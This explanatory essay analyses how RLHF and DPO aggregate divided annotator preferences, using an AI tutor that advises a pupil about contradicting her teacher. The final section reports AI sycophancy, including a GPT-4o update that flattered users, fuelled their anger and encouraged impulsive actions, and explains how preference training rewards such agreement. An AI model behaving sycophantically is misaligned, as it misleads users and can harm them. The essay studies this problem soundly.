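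M wins because the Borda count measures how far apart two answers are in each annotator's ranking. The objection camp puts C one place above M. The deference camp puts M two places above C, with D between them. That makes 60 × 1 = 60 points for C against 40 × 2 = 80 points for M. In effect, the fit treats the deference camp's preference as twice as strong only because D was on the list.

### What decides whether the compromise wins

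Preference training can seem to favour compromise. Halpern and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the Borda winner as the answer that no group of annotators strongly objects to. They also report the classic complaint that the Borda rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A tutor trained this way might tell every pupil with a complaint to "talk it over with someone you trust".

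But M's win is fragile. Let p be the objection camp's share of the annotators, and d the share of the candidate answers that are of type D. Against an opponent of type C or M, C's win rate is p − 1/2 higher than M's. Against an opponent of type D, M's win rate is 1 − p higher than C's. Weighting these by how often each opponent turns up, M beats C only if

d > 2p − 1

If p is 0.6, D-type answers must make up more than a fifth of the candidates. If the three types are equally common, the objection camp must make up less than two thirds of the annotators.

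| Objection camp | D-type answers among the candidates | Labels used | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | one third | all | M |
| 70% | one third | all | C |
| 60% | one tenth | all | C |
| 60% | one third | majority only | C |

The result in the second row depends on which annotators the developer hires. Hiring a few more from schools that reward argument can change it from M to C, even if nobody changes their mind.

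The third row depends on the model that writes the candidate answers. In the Meta survey described earlier, only 15% of ordinary answer sets included a traditional answer, so at most 15% of the answers were traditional. If deferential answers to classroom prompts are about as rare, D falls short of the required one-fifth share and C wins. Even the more varied sets might not help, because one traditional answer out of four in 60% of sets is still only 15% of all answers. The deference camp can therefore lose its first choice, M, because the candidate answers included too few examples of its second choice, D.

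The fourth row shows the effect of keeping only the majority label for each pair. C beats both M and D, and M beats D, so C comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting to majority labels amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majority votes they win. An answer that wins all its votes, as C does here, comes first whatever the mix of candidates. However, the deference camp has no influence.

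Majority labels don't always produce a clear winner, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of the annotators rank the answers C, M, D, another third M, D, C, and the rest D, C, M. Two thirds prefer C to M, two thirds prefer M to D, and two thirds prefer D to C. Each answer wins one majority vote and loses one, so the order again depends on the mix of candidates.

Many datasets have only one annotator per pair, so there is no majority vote to take. The disagreement stays in the data as conflicting labels on similar pairs, and the fitted model should be closer to the Borda result. Two teams could therefore use the same annotators, with the same views, and train tutors that give this pupil opposite advice, because one team collected several labels per pair and took a vote while the other collected only one. Annotators who understand the rule may also gain by misreporting their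 rankings.

### When a minority has more at stake

With only two answers, no compromise is possible, and the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

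If 80% of users are high-income, the share suggested in the paper, the fitted score for leaving the grant out is log(80/20), or about 1.39 points, higher than the score for mentioning it. The gap would be the same if the low-income students were only mildly interested in the grant, because the comparisons don't record strength of preference.

Adding annotators from the minority would narrow the lead but might not reverse it. If the company recruited low-income students until they made up 40% of the sample, the lead would fall to about 0.41, and leaving the grant out would still win. To reverse that result, the company would have to recruit them well beyond their share of its users or give their labels extra weight, and it could justify either step only by deciding that their need counts for more. Monitoring could plausibly divide a classroom in the same way. Most pupils may find it mildly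 reassuring that a tutor reports worrying messages to the school, while a few have good reason to fear what happens when the school phones home.

Asking people to rate answers on a scale would capture some of this difference in strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to such ratings, instead of to choices, recovers the average value of each answer, but they warn that this could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide. Disagreement is sometimes harmless even when scores are fitted to choices. If people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer, then, under mild conditions, the scores still rank the answers by average value. Reactions to the Pell Grant don't fit that pattern, since a small group cares intensely about one of the two answers.

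### Near-duplicate answers

The share of D-type answers can also change by accident. With one answer of each type and the 60-to-40 split, M wins. Adding three paraphrases of C reduces D-type answers to one sixth of the candidates, below the required fifth, so C wins. Oddly, adding three paraphrases of M instead would also make C win, because D's share would fall by the same amount.

Voting theorists call such copies clones. Halpern and colleagues argue that clones arise naturally in preference data, because a language model tends to give the same few answers in many wordings. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that when someone adds an answer very similar to an existing one, a robust method should give the two nearly the same score and hardly change the scores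 of all the other answers. They prove that the standard fit fails this test.

Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. The method represents each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to texts with similar meanings. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights.

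Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square with sides of length 1. Three answers sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They add a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1). The original's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy gets about 0.395, so their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original's 0.375. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If every answer counted equally, adding the copy would have raised the third answer's share, including the copy, from a third to a half.

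The fitted scores now rank answers by a weighted win rate. In the classroom example, M wins if the D-type answers have more than a fifth of the total weight, regardless of how many of them the model produced.

To try the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". The model also simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, the standard fit gave its highest average score to romance. After the team added near-copies, or clones, art scored highest. The weighted fit gave roughly the same averages on both datasets. The case study shows that the problem can occur with real text and a neural reward model, but the annotators were simulated and the team added the clones deliberately. Procaccia and colleagues say they don't know how common clones are in practice.

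The fix also depends on the embedding, because the proof assumes that answers close together in the embedding are worth nearly the same to every annotator. This assumption is hard to meet for classroom norms. "I think you're wrong about the treaty, sir" and "I think you're wrong about the treaty" would be very close together in most embeddings, but in some schools leaving out "sir" would get a pupil into trouble. An embedding might also place a polite objection very close to a respectful question, although the example depends on the difference between them.

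A tutor's developers could avoid some of this by sorting candidate answers by hand into types such as C, M and D, and giving each type a fixed total weight. Choosing the weights would then be an explicit decision about the norm. With equal weights, D would get a third of the weight and M would win.

### When the fitted score overrules everyone

So far the reward model could give each answer any score. A real one can't do this, because it has to score answers that no annotator has seen. It computes each score from features of the text, and different answers share features.

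Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features:

r(y) = θ₁ φ₁(y) + θ₂ φ₂(y) + …

The φ's are numbers that describe the answer, and training adjusts only the weights, θ. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training a single new layer on top.

Such a score can't produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with one feature and three answers, whose feature values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the answers from highest value to lowest and a negative weight reverses that order, so only two of the six possible orders are available. If the feature measures how far an answer defers to the teacher, with C at 0, M at 1 and D at 2, then M can't come first, because a straight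 line never peaks in the middle. M was the compromise that came first in the free fit. Fitted to the same 100 annotators, this reward model gives C about 1.15, M about 0.58 and D 0.

Ge and colleagues prove that a weighted-sum score can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. This can't happen with free scores, because an answer that everyone prefers also has the higher Borda score. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses.

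Their proof starts from three answers with two features. In a classroom version, the features are how strongly an answer backs the pupil and how well it explains the evidence. Answer U scores 2 for backing and 1 for evidence, V scores 1 and 1, and W scores 0 and 0. Sixty annotators value each point of backing at 1 and each point of evidence at 3, so they rank the answers U, V, W. Forty value backing at −1 and evidence at 0, so they rank them W, V, U. Every pair therefore splits 60 to 40. Because the splits are equal, the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced. The backing scores are already evenly spaced, so the fit gives backing a weight of about 0.27 and evidence a weight of 0. The comparisons don't show that the 60 care most about evidence.

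We can now add a near-copy of each answer, with 0.02 less backing and 0.01 more evidence. Each copy is worth 0.01 more than its original to the 60 annotators and 0.02 more to the 40, so all 100 prefer it. But when we fit the reward model to all six answers, the weights become roughly 0.24 for backing and 0.06 for evidence, and every copy scores about 0.004 lower than its original. The unanimous labels move the weights in the right direction, but only weakly, because the answers in those pairs differ so little. The pairs that split the annotators 60 to 40 mostly determine the weights.

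The published proof uses the same construction. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof includes two answers that differ by a vanishingly small amount. Everyone ranks them the same way, but the fitted reward reverses that order. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say the theorem still holds once the value is corrected.

Ge and colleagues prove that any weighted-sum method that looks only at which answer the majority prefers will also overrule unanimous annotators in some cases. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends this result from weighted sums to polynomials of limited degree. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, the same paper shows that the fitted model does respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly,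 though it can still go against a majority. Developers rarely have that much control over which answers they compare.

Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's score depart slightly from the weighted sum so that the adjusted scores can respect unanimous and majority preferences. These adjustments don't help with new answers, so the method also penalises the weighted sum itself for each such preference it gets wrong. On a dataset of real deliberations with separate labels for each annotator, the resulting weights violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the ordinary fit.

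It is hard to say how much the unanimity failure matters for a working tutor. The theorem shows that bad cases exist but doesn't show that they are common, and a gap of 0.004 points would hardly change a tutor's behaviour. Many developers also train the features along with the weights, and Halpern and colleagues describe the fixed-feature model as a convenient special case. The one-feature example seems the more practical warning. A reward model that has learned "deferential" and "challenging" as the two ends of a single scale may have trouble giving its highest score to anything between them, whatever the annotators prefer.

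Developers can check for both problems with pairs that several people judged. They can count how often the reward model reverses a unanimous choice, and test whether it ever scores a middle answer above both extremes when the annotators' Borda scores rank it above them.

### Values that come from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its skews can come from that language model as well as from annotators and voting rules. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the language model's values carry over.

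Researchers tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score the words in its vocabulary as possible answers. They then used a psychological dictionary to compare agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern a person's own goals, with communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships with others. Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the rankings reflect approval. The differences were medium-sized.

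The Llama-based models also ranked words about authority higher than the other family did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing. This looks more like a general tendency to score such words highly than a preference for authority, so it seems to be weak evidence about deference to teachers.

Developers of different reward models use different data, so the comparison alone couldn't show where the gap came from. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before they were turned into reward models, even in versions that had only been pretrained. They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

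In tests on different-sized subsets of a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. That may not be enough for other models. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's training method was designed to preserve the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

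These results are compatible with the Borda theorem, which gives the base model no influence, because the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and lets each answer's score vary freely. With limited data, the annotators' choices determine the scores of answers like those they compared, and the base model determines much of the rest. For a tutor, there is probably very little relevant data. A dataset with 200,000 comparisons may have only a few hundred about whether a pupil should contradict a teacher, so training on 100,000 general pairs could leave the base model's tendency on that norm almost unchanged.

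The experiments used mostly one-word answers, and the team's own reward models had only two or three billion parameters. A preference for "freedom" over "love" doesn't show how a reward model would score three paragraphs of advice to a pupil. Still, the two camps in the classroom example divide over something similar to agency and communion, since one puts the pupil's own argument first and the other her relationship with the teacher.

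Developers can test for an inherited leaning by training two reward models on the same labels from different base models and comparing their scores on held-out classroom pairs. If the two models rank C and M differently, the choice of base model determined the ranking, not the labels. If they rank them the same way but most annotators don't, the cause is more likely to be the mix of candidates, the treatment of the labels or a limitation that both models share. Recruiting more annotators from the deference camp might not fix any of these. In the example, adding D-type answers to the candidates could change the winner with the same 100 people.

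## What optimising against the merged score adds

For the pupil who thinks her teacher is wrong, the merged reward model scored the respectful question (M) at 1.55, open objection (C) at 1.24 and acceptance (D) at 0. M leads C by only about 0.3 points. But pupils see only the answers of a policy that developers have trained to score well, and this training can make the policy choose M almost every time.

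### From a small lead to a single answer

Suppose the starting model gives the three answers equal probability. Training multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so at β = 1 the policy gives a pupil M about 51% of the time, C 38% and D 11%. At β = 0.1 it gives M about 95% of the time, D almost never, and C under 5% of the time, even though C is the first choice of 60 of the 100 annotators.

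Developers add the KL penalty to limit drift from the starting model, but it does little here. A policy that always gives M has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.1, from the starting model, which is the maximum for any policy over these three answers. At β = 0.1 the penalty is therefore at most 0.11 points, while always giving M raises the average reward by about 0.62. At β = 1 the penalty for always giving M would be about 1.1 points, more than the gain in reward.

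With only two answers the effect has a simple formula. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a result that in terms of odds becomes

policy's odds of B = starting odds of B × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

where p is the share of annotators who prefer B. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the annotators' odds to the 10th power or higher. The table shows how often the policy gives B if the starting model is indifferent.

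| Annotators who prefer B | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost always |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost always |

The policy reproduces the split only at β = 1. Smaller values exaggerate it, even when the split arose by chance. If a population is evenly divided and 100 of its members each judge the pair once, the result will be 55 to 45 or more lopsided over a third of the time. At β = 0.1, a 55-to-45 split produces a policy that gives the majority's preferred answer 88% of the time, so chance variation in the sample could determine what a tutor says about deference.

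Without any KL penalty, the top-scoring answer gets all the probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, calls this preference collapse and credits the term to Xiao and others.

Amplifying the majority preference isn't always harmful. If 95% of annotators prefer the correct answer to 7 × 8, a tutor shouldn't give the wrong one 5% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about HH, where raters disagree 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement is probably noise, so favouring the majority removes some of the errors. But developers normally set one β for the whole training run, so a value chosen to suit arithmetic also determines how strongly the model favours the majority view on whether pupils should contradict their teachers.

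### Two populations with the same comparisons

M might still be the right answer to settle on, depending on how much each camp cares. The comparisons don't show this if annotators always pick the answer they value more. The table gives two sets of values, on a scale from 0 to 1, that both fit the annotators' rankings.

| | C | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First population** | | | |
| Objection camp (60) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
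| Deference camp (40) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| **Second population** | | | |
| Objection camp (60) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Deference camp (40) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

In the first population, M is nearly ideal for everybody. In the second, the deference camp would be almost as happy with C, while the objection camp finds M nearly useless. Both populations produce the same labels on every pair, so they produce the same reward model and policy.

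In the first population, training raises people's average value from 0.62 under the starting model to 0.74 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. In the second, it rises from 0.60 to 0.64 and then falls to 0.48, which is worse than no training. The average reward rises from 0.93 to 1.26 to 1.53 in both cases, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss the fall in the second population.

Oddly, less reliable annotators would help. Suppose they choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a choice sharpness η of 5. Someone who values two answers almost equally then picks each about half the time, so the win rates reflect how strong the preferences are. C now beats M 38% of the time in the first population and 74% in the second, and the fitted scores put the best answer first in both.

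Even noisy choices don't fully reveal how strong preferences are, because the logistic curve flattens out and a very strong preference changes the win rate only a little more than a strong one does. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can therefore have identical win rates and different average values, even with just two answers and unlimited data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices combined with response times are enough to estimate the average preference of an anonymous pool if all annotators are equally cautious before they commit to a choice. That assumption seems doubtful for a pool that spans several languages and school systems.

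### How large the loss can get

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst loss that such missing information can cause. Let AvgUtil(π) be the average utility that people get from the answers of a policy π. The distortion of a training method is

worst case of [highest AvgUtil of any policy within the KL limit] / [AvgUtil of the policy that the method delivers]

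The worst case covers all populations, starting models and KL limits. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and 3 means it can deliver as little as a third of the best average.

The analysis covers one prompt at a time. It assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model using their own utilities and a common sharpness η (which Gölz and colleagues write as β). It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that can give the answers any probabilities the KL limit allows. Under these assumptions, DPO and RLHF return the same policy, so they have the same distortion.

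| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between about η and about η²/4 | grows exponentially with η, or has no bound, depending on how developers draw the pairs |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about η/2 | at least about η/2 |

These are approximations for large η. Gölz and colleagues give the example of people who pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, which puts η at about 4.6. The exact minimum for any method is then 2.34, and the exact ceiling for RLHF without a KL limit is about 5.5. Nash learning, an alternative covered later, reaches the minimum.

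A classroom version of their construction shows why no method can do better. Suppose one of many answers is in the home language of 19 people out of 100, who value it at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81 can't read it, so they value it at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With η at 4.6, the 19 pick the home-language answer 99% of the time and the 81 pick it about 39% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. The home-language answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the rest have 0.081, but nothing in the data shows which answer has the higher average.

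The ceiling for RLHF comes from bounding the logistic curve with straight lines. Write U(y) for the average utility of answer y. For any two answers,

η[ℓ U(y) − L U(z)] ≤ P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ η[L U(y) − ℓ U(z)]

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at zero and ℓ = [σ(η) − 1/2] / η is its average slope between 0 and η. Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the Borda winner, b. Let y* be the answer with the highest average utility and Ū the average utility of a randomly drawn candidate. Applying the upper bound to b and the lower bound to y*, and using the fact that b's Borda score is at least as high, gives

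L U(b) + (L − ℓ) Ū ≥ ℓ U(y*)

The Borda winner also wins at least half its comparisons, so by the upper bound Ū is at most (L/ℓ) U(b). Substituting this gives U(y*) / U(b) ≤ (L/ℓ)². At η = 4.6, L/ℓ is 2.34, so the ratio is at most about 5.5.

A KL limit makes the outcome much worse when the answers in the comparisons differ from those the starting model tends to give. The example in the proof can be adapted to a classroom in a community that values deference. Nearly everyone there values D at 1, M at 1/η and C at 0, while a tiny minority values C at 1 and the other two at 0. The developers took their candidate answers from elsewhere, and almost every comparison includes D, so the scores of M and C depend on how often each beats D. Most annotators hardly ever pick either over D. The minority almost always pick C over D but choose at random between M and D, and these few extra wins for C can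 raise its score above M's.

D has the highest score, but the starting model almost never gives it, and the KL limit stops training from making it common. Training instead moves the policy from an even mix of M and C to C alone, which the limit allows. A tutor for a deferential community ends up telling every pupil to object openly. If almost all comparisons are against D and the minority is just large enough to lift C above M, always giving M would have been worth about six times as much as always giving C at η = 4.6, and over 600 times as much at η = 10.

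RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if developers don't draw the two answers in a pair independently. One example of non-independent sampling is pairing each answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model. However, the theorem shows only that some non-independent sampling schemes lead to unbounded distortion.

These bounds describe the least favourable population, so they don't predict the loss in a typical project. In the first population above, the same method gives nearly the best possible result. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how bad RLHF can get when developers draw the compared answers from the starting model, which is common practice. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, return to the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and call it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. In their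 lay summary, they also focus on the mismatch between the training data and the starting model's outputs, so drawing candidates from the model being trained looks like a sensible precaution.

Few measurements exist for real populations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person from them, and measured the results on held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, which means the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility. That loss is modest, but the figure doesn't cover RLHF or DPO, and people probably feel less strongly about coffee than about how their children should speak to a teacher.

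### DPO when annotators differ

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, work out what DPO does when there are several types of annotator, each with its own reward. Their target is the policy that maximises the average reward across types, less the usual KL penalty. DPO would find it if

average of σ(reward gap) = σ(average reward gap)

This holds when all annotators have the same preference gap but generally fails otherwise. Suppose 40% of annotators value B over A by 5 points and 60% value A over B by 2. The average gap favours B by 0.8 points, but only about 47% of choices go to B, so DPO moves the policy toward A.

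It instead maximises the Borda score, which depends on the candidate answers, as described in the previous section. Shirali and colleagues checked how often this matters using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then varied how often each option appeared as a candidate. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than a quarter of the probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The data came from opinion surveys, not chatbot answers, but the results suggest that most rankings are stable and a sizeable minority are not.

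Uneven data can make DPO favour a worse answer even when everyone agrees. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a synthetic test with three answers whose true rewards were 1, 2 and 0. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO made the second answer, the best one, the most likely, at 48%. With 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and only five for each of the other pairs, the second answer became the least likely, at 21%.

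More information about the annotators helps, but only to a limited extent. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. If one person of every type judges each pair, however, a direct method (one that trains the policy without a reward model) can be consistent, meaning that it finds the best policy with enough data. Their version keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. When the types choose independently by the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they all pick B rather than all pick A are exp(sum of their reward gaps), and that sum is the average gap times the number of types. DPO's loss therefore works on these pairs once its reward gap is multiplied by the number of types.

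This method discards most of the data. If each of ten types is equally likely to prefer either response in a pair, all ten agree about once in 500 times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every consistent direct loss of this kind must discard the pairs on which types disagree. This is a serious problem for a classroom norm, because two camps with firm views will almost never agree by chance, so the pairs about that norm will drop out. Developers who want to use all their data must accept an approximation or train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

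The team tested the consistent loss on Llama-3-8B with relabelled HH data. Three simulated types preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Ordinary DPO agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the consistent loss on 71.7%. With separate reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Accounting for the types therefore added about four points in both cases, but the researchers had to resample labels for every pair until all three types agreed. Using a reward model instead of DPO raised agreement by 22 points, so disagreement between the types was not the main source of DPO's errors here.

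Disagreement among annotators also makes it harder to meet the condition Yang and colleagues set for DPO and RLHF to coincide, which is that the preferred answer ends up the more likely one under the optimal policy. They assume one shared reward, but when annotators are divided, the fitted reward gap between the two answers is smaller. If 90% prefer B to A, B can become the more likely answer at β = 1 as long as the starting model is less than nine times as likely to give A as B. If 60% prefer B, that limit falls to 1.5 times, though lowering β to 0.1 raises it to about 58 times. A contested answer that the starting model rarely gives can therefore stay rare after training even though most annotators prefer it.

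Yang and colleagues add that DPO slows down as the two answers approach equal likelihood, and may stop before reaching it. How much it slows depends on β. If B starts out 100 times less likely than A, the pull toward B starts at 0.5. By the time the answers are equally likely, it has fallen to 0.01 with β = 1, but only to 0.39 with β = 0.1. The slowdown looks mild at commonly used values of β.

A DPO run that goes on too long could also collapse further than the table of splits predicts. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and others, who found that DPO's implicit rewards tend to grow without limit. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the preferred response has won every recorded comparison, and the loss then has no minimum.

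### Lost variety in trained models

The formulas describe ideal training, but real runs stop early, cover many prompts at once and share parameters between answers. Slocum and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on HH for 5,000 steps. They trained one version with DPO and others with a modified loss. The modified loss splits the KL penalty into a part that keeps answers plausible under the starting model and a part that rewards variety, so the researchers could raise the second part alone.

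They asked the models for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, and compared 100 stories on features such as the doctor's name and gender. The DPO model wrote fluent stories but often reused the same name and family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4, which makes each word choice more random, increased variety but also produced strings of non-words. The modified loss increased variety with much less damage to the text. Because the data and the base model were the same, much of the repetition can be attributed to the training objective rather than the annotators' tastes.

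A model's repeated use of one name for a doctor does not show that it would suppress a view about teachers, and the evidence on viewpoints is thinner. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Wang and others, which found that models trained with RLHF under the standard KL penalty expressed a limited range of political views. Wang and others blamed the KL term, as Slocum and colleagues do, although developers commonly add it to preserve variety. Both descriptions of the term are accurate, because the penalty is large when the policy gives answers that the starting model would hardly ever give, but small when the policy merely stops giving some of the starting model's usual answers, as with the penalty of log 3 above.

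Shirali and colleagues found a different kind of loss in a small simulation. Three equally common types of people each had a favourite answer, at −10, 0 and 10 on a circle of 40 positions. The policy with the highest average reward favoured answers near −10 and 10, but DPO favoured answers near 0, which served the middle type best. The rewards were invented, but the simulation shows that a collapsed policy can settle on an answer that isn't the best on average.

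### What to plot

The most useful plot shows the share of each type of answer as training proceeds. For each contested prompt, developers can sample about 200 answers from the starting model and from several checkpoints, sort them into types such as C, M and D, and plot the shares against the KL divergence from the starting model. Horizontal lines showing the share of annotators who rank each type first make a collapse easy to see. If C starts at 33% and falls below 5% while its line is at 60%, optimisation caused the collapse. If C was already at 2% before training, the cause lies in the starting model. A type that never appears in 200 samples probably has a probability below about 1.5%.

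A second plot shows the amplification. Each point is a pair of answer types that several people judged. The horizontal axis shows the annotators' log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], and the vertical axis shows how far training moved the policy's log-odds between the same two types. In the ideal two-answer case, the points lie on a line with slope 1/β. A slope of 1 means that training shifts the odds in proportion to the annotators' split, and a slope of 10 means that it turns 60 to 40 into 98 to 2. Plotting arithmetic prompts and contested norms in different colours shows whether the slope is the same for both, which matters because a steep slope is welcome for arithmetic but needs justification for contested norms.

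Neither plot would distinguish the two populations, because both plots rely on choices. To tell the populations apart, developers need a small panel from each community to rate sampled answers on a scale at several values of β. They can then plot each community's average rating next to the average reward. In the second population, the reward would keep rising while the objection camp's average value fell from 0.43 at β = 1 to 0.14 at β = 0.1.

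## Checking how a tutor handles deference and critique

When a pupil tells a tutor that her teacher is wrong, the reply involves three separate questions: whether pupils should challenge teachers, whether a tutor should contradict a pupil, and how bluntly a tutor should criticise a pupil's work. Communities can answer these in any combination. For example, parents who would be ashamed if their child contradicted a teacher in class may still want a tutor to say plainly that the child's essay is weak.

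A single preference label doesn't distinguish between these questions. In the history-teacher example, the answer that helps the pupil object also agrees with her, and the answer that advises her to accept the correction also contradicts her. An annotator may pick the first because they believe pupils should argue with teachers or because they like answers that take the user's side, and the reward model gets the same label either way.

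Developers can separate the two motives by adding pupils who trust the teacher.

| | Reply agrees with the pupil | Reply contradicts the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil doubts the teacher | supports a challenge | supports the teacher |
| Pupil trusts the teacher | supports the teacher | supports a challenge |

Suppose a tutor supports a challenge in 85% of conversations with doubting pupils and in 35% of conversations with trusting pupils about the same point. The average, 60%, measures how much the tutor leans toward challenge, and the 50-point gap measures how far it follows the pupil. A test with only doubting pupils would have put the leaning at 85%.

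### Classroom expectations and power distance

The best-known figures on deference across countries are the power-distance scores of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept unequal power. Hofstede calculated the scores from surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973, with questions such as how often staff were afraid to disagree with their managers. His original scores run from 11 for Austria to 104 for Malaysia. In a 1986 article on teaching and learning, he applied the idea to schools, suggesting that pupils may contradict a teacher where power distance is small but not where it is large.

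The scores are weak evidence about classrooms. The IBM respondents did not answer as pupils or teachers, and their answers are more than fifty years old. Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, argued in 2002 that one company's staff cannot represent a nation, and that Hofstede had assumed national culture was uniform without showing it. Hofstede himself warned against using a country's score to describe an individual. The scores are mainly relevant to whether pupils should challenge teachers, and hardly relevant to how bluntly a tutor should mark an essay.

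Educators within one country can disagree too. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, a study run entirely in German, 23 experts rated 48 principles for AI in teaching and failed to reach consensus on 19 of them. The experts did agree that AI should promote critical thinking. But a panel familiar with German educational debate can agree on something that parents elsewhere, or in another part of the same city, would reject.

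### How preference data rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others as evidence that preference training encourages it. A slight bias in the labels is enough, because training with a small β amplifies any narrow majority preference, including one for answers that agree with the user.

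The bias is probably stronger when people judge answers to their own messages, as participants did in PRISM, because the answers may then contradict their own views rather than a stranger's. Ratings from ordinary users have the same weakness.

The best-documented case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

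OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

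The account gives no weights, but an invented example shows how a small change in them could matter. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 2 points lower on user ratings. If ratings get 30% of the weight, the correction's combined score is 0.1 points higher than the flattering reply's. If they get 40%, it is 0.2 points lower. At β = 0.1, and with a starting model equally likely to give either reply, the policy would correct the user 73% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

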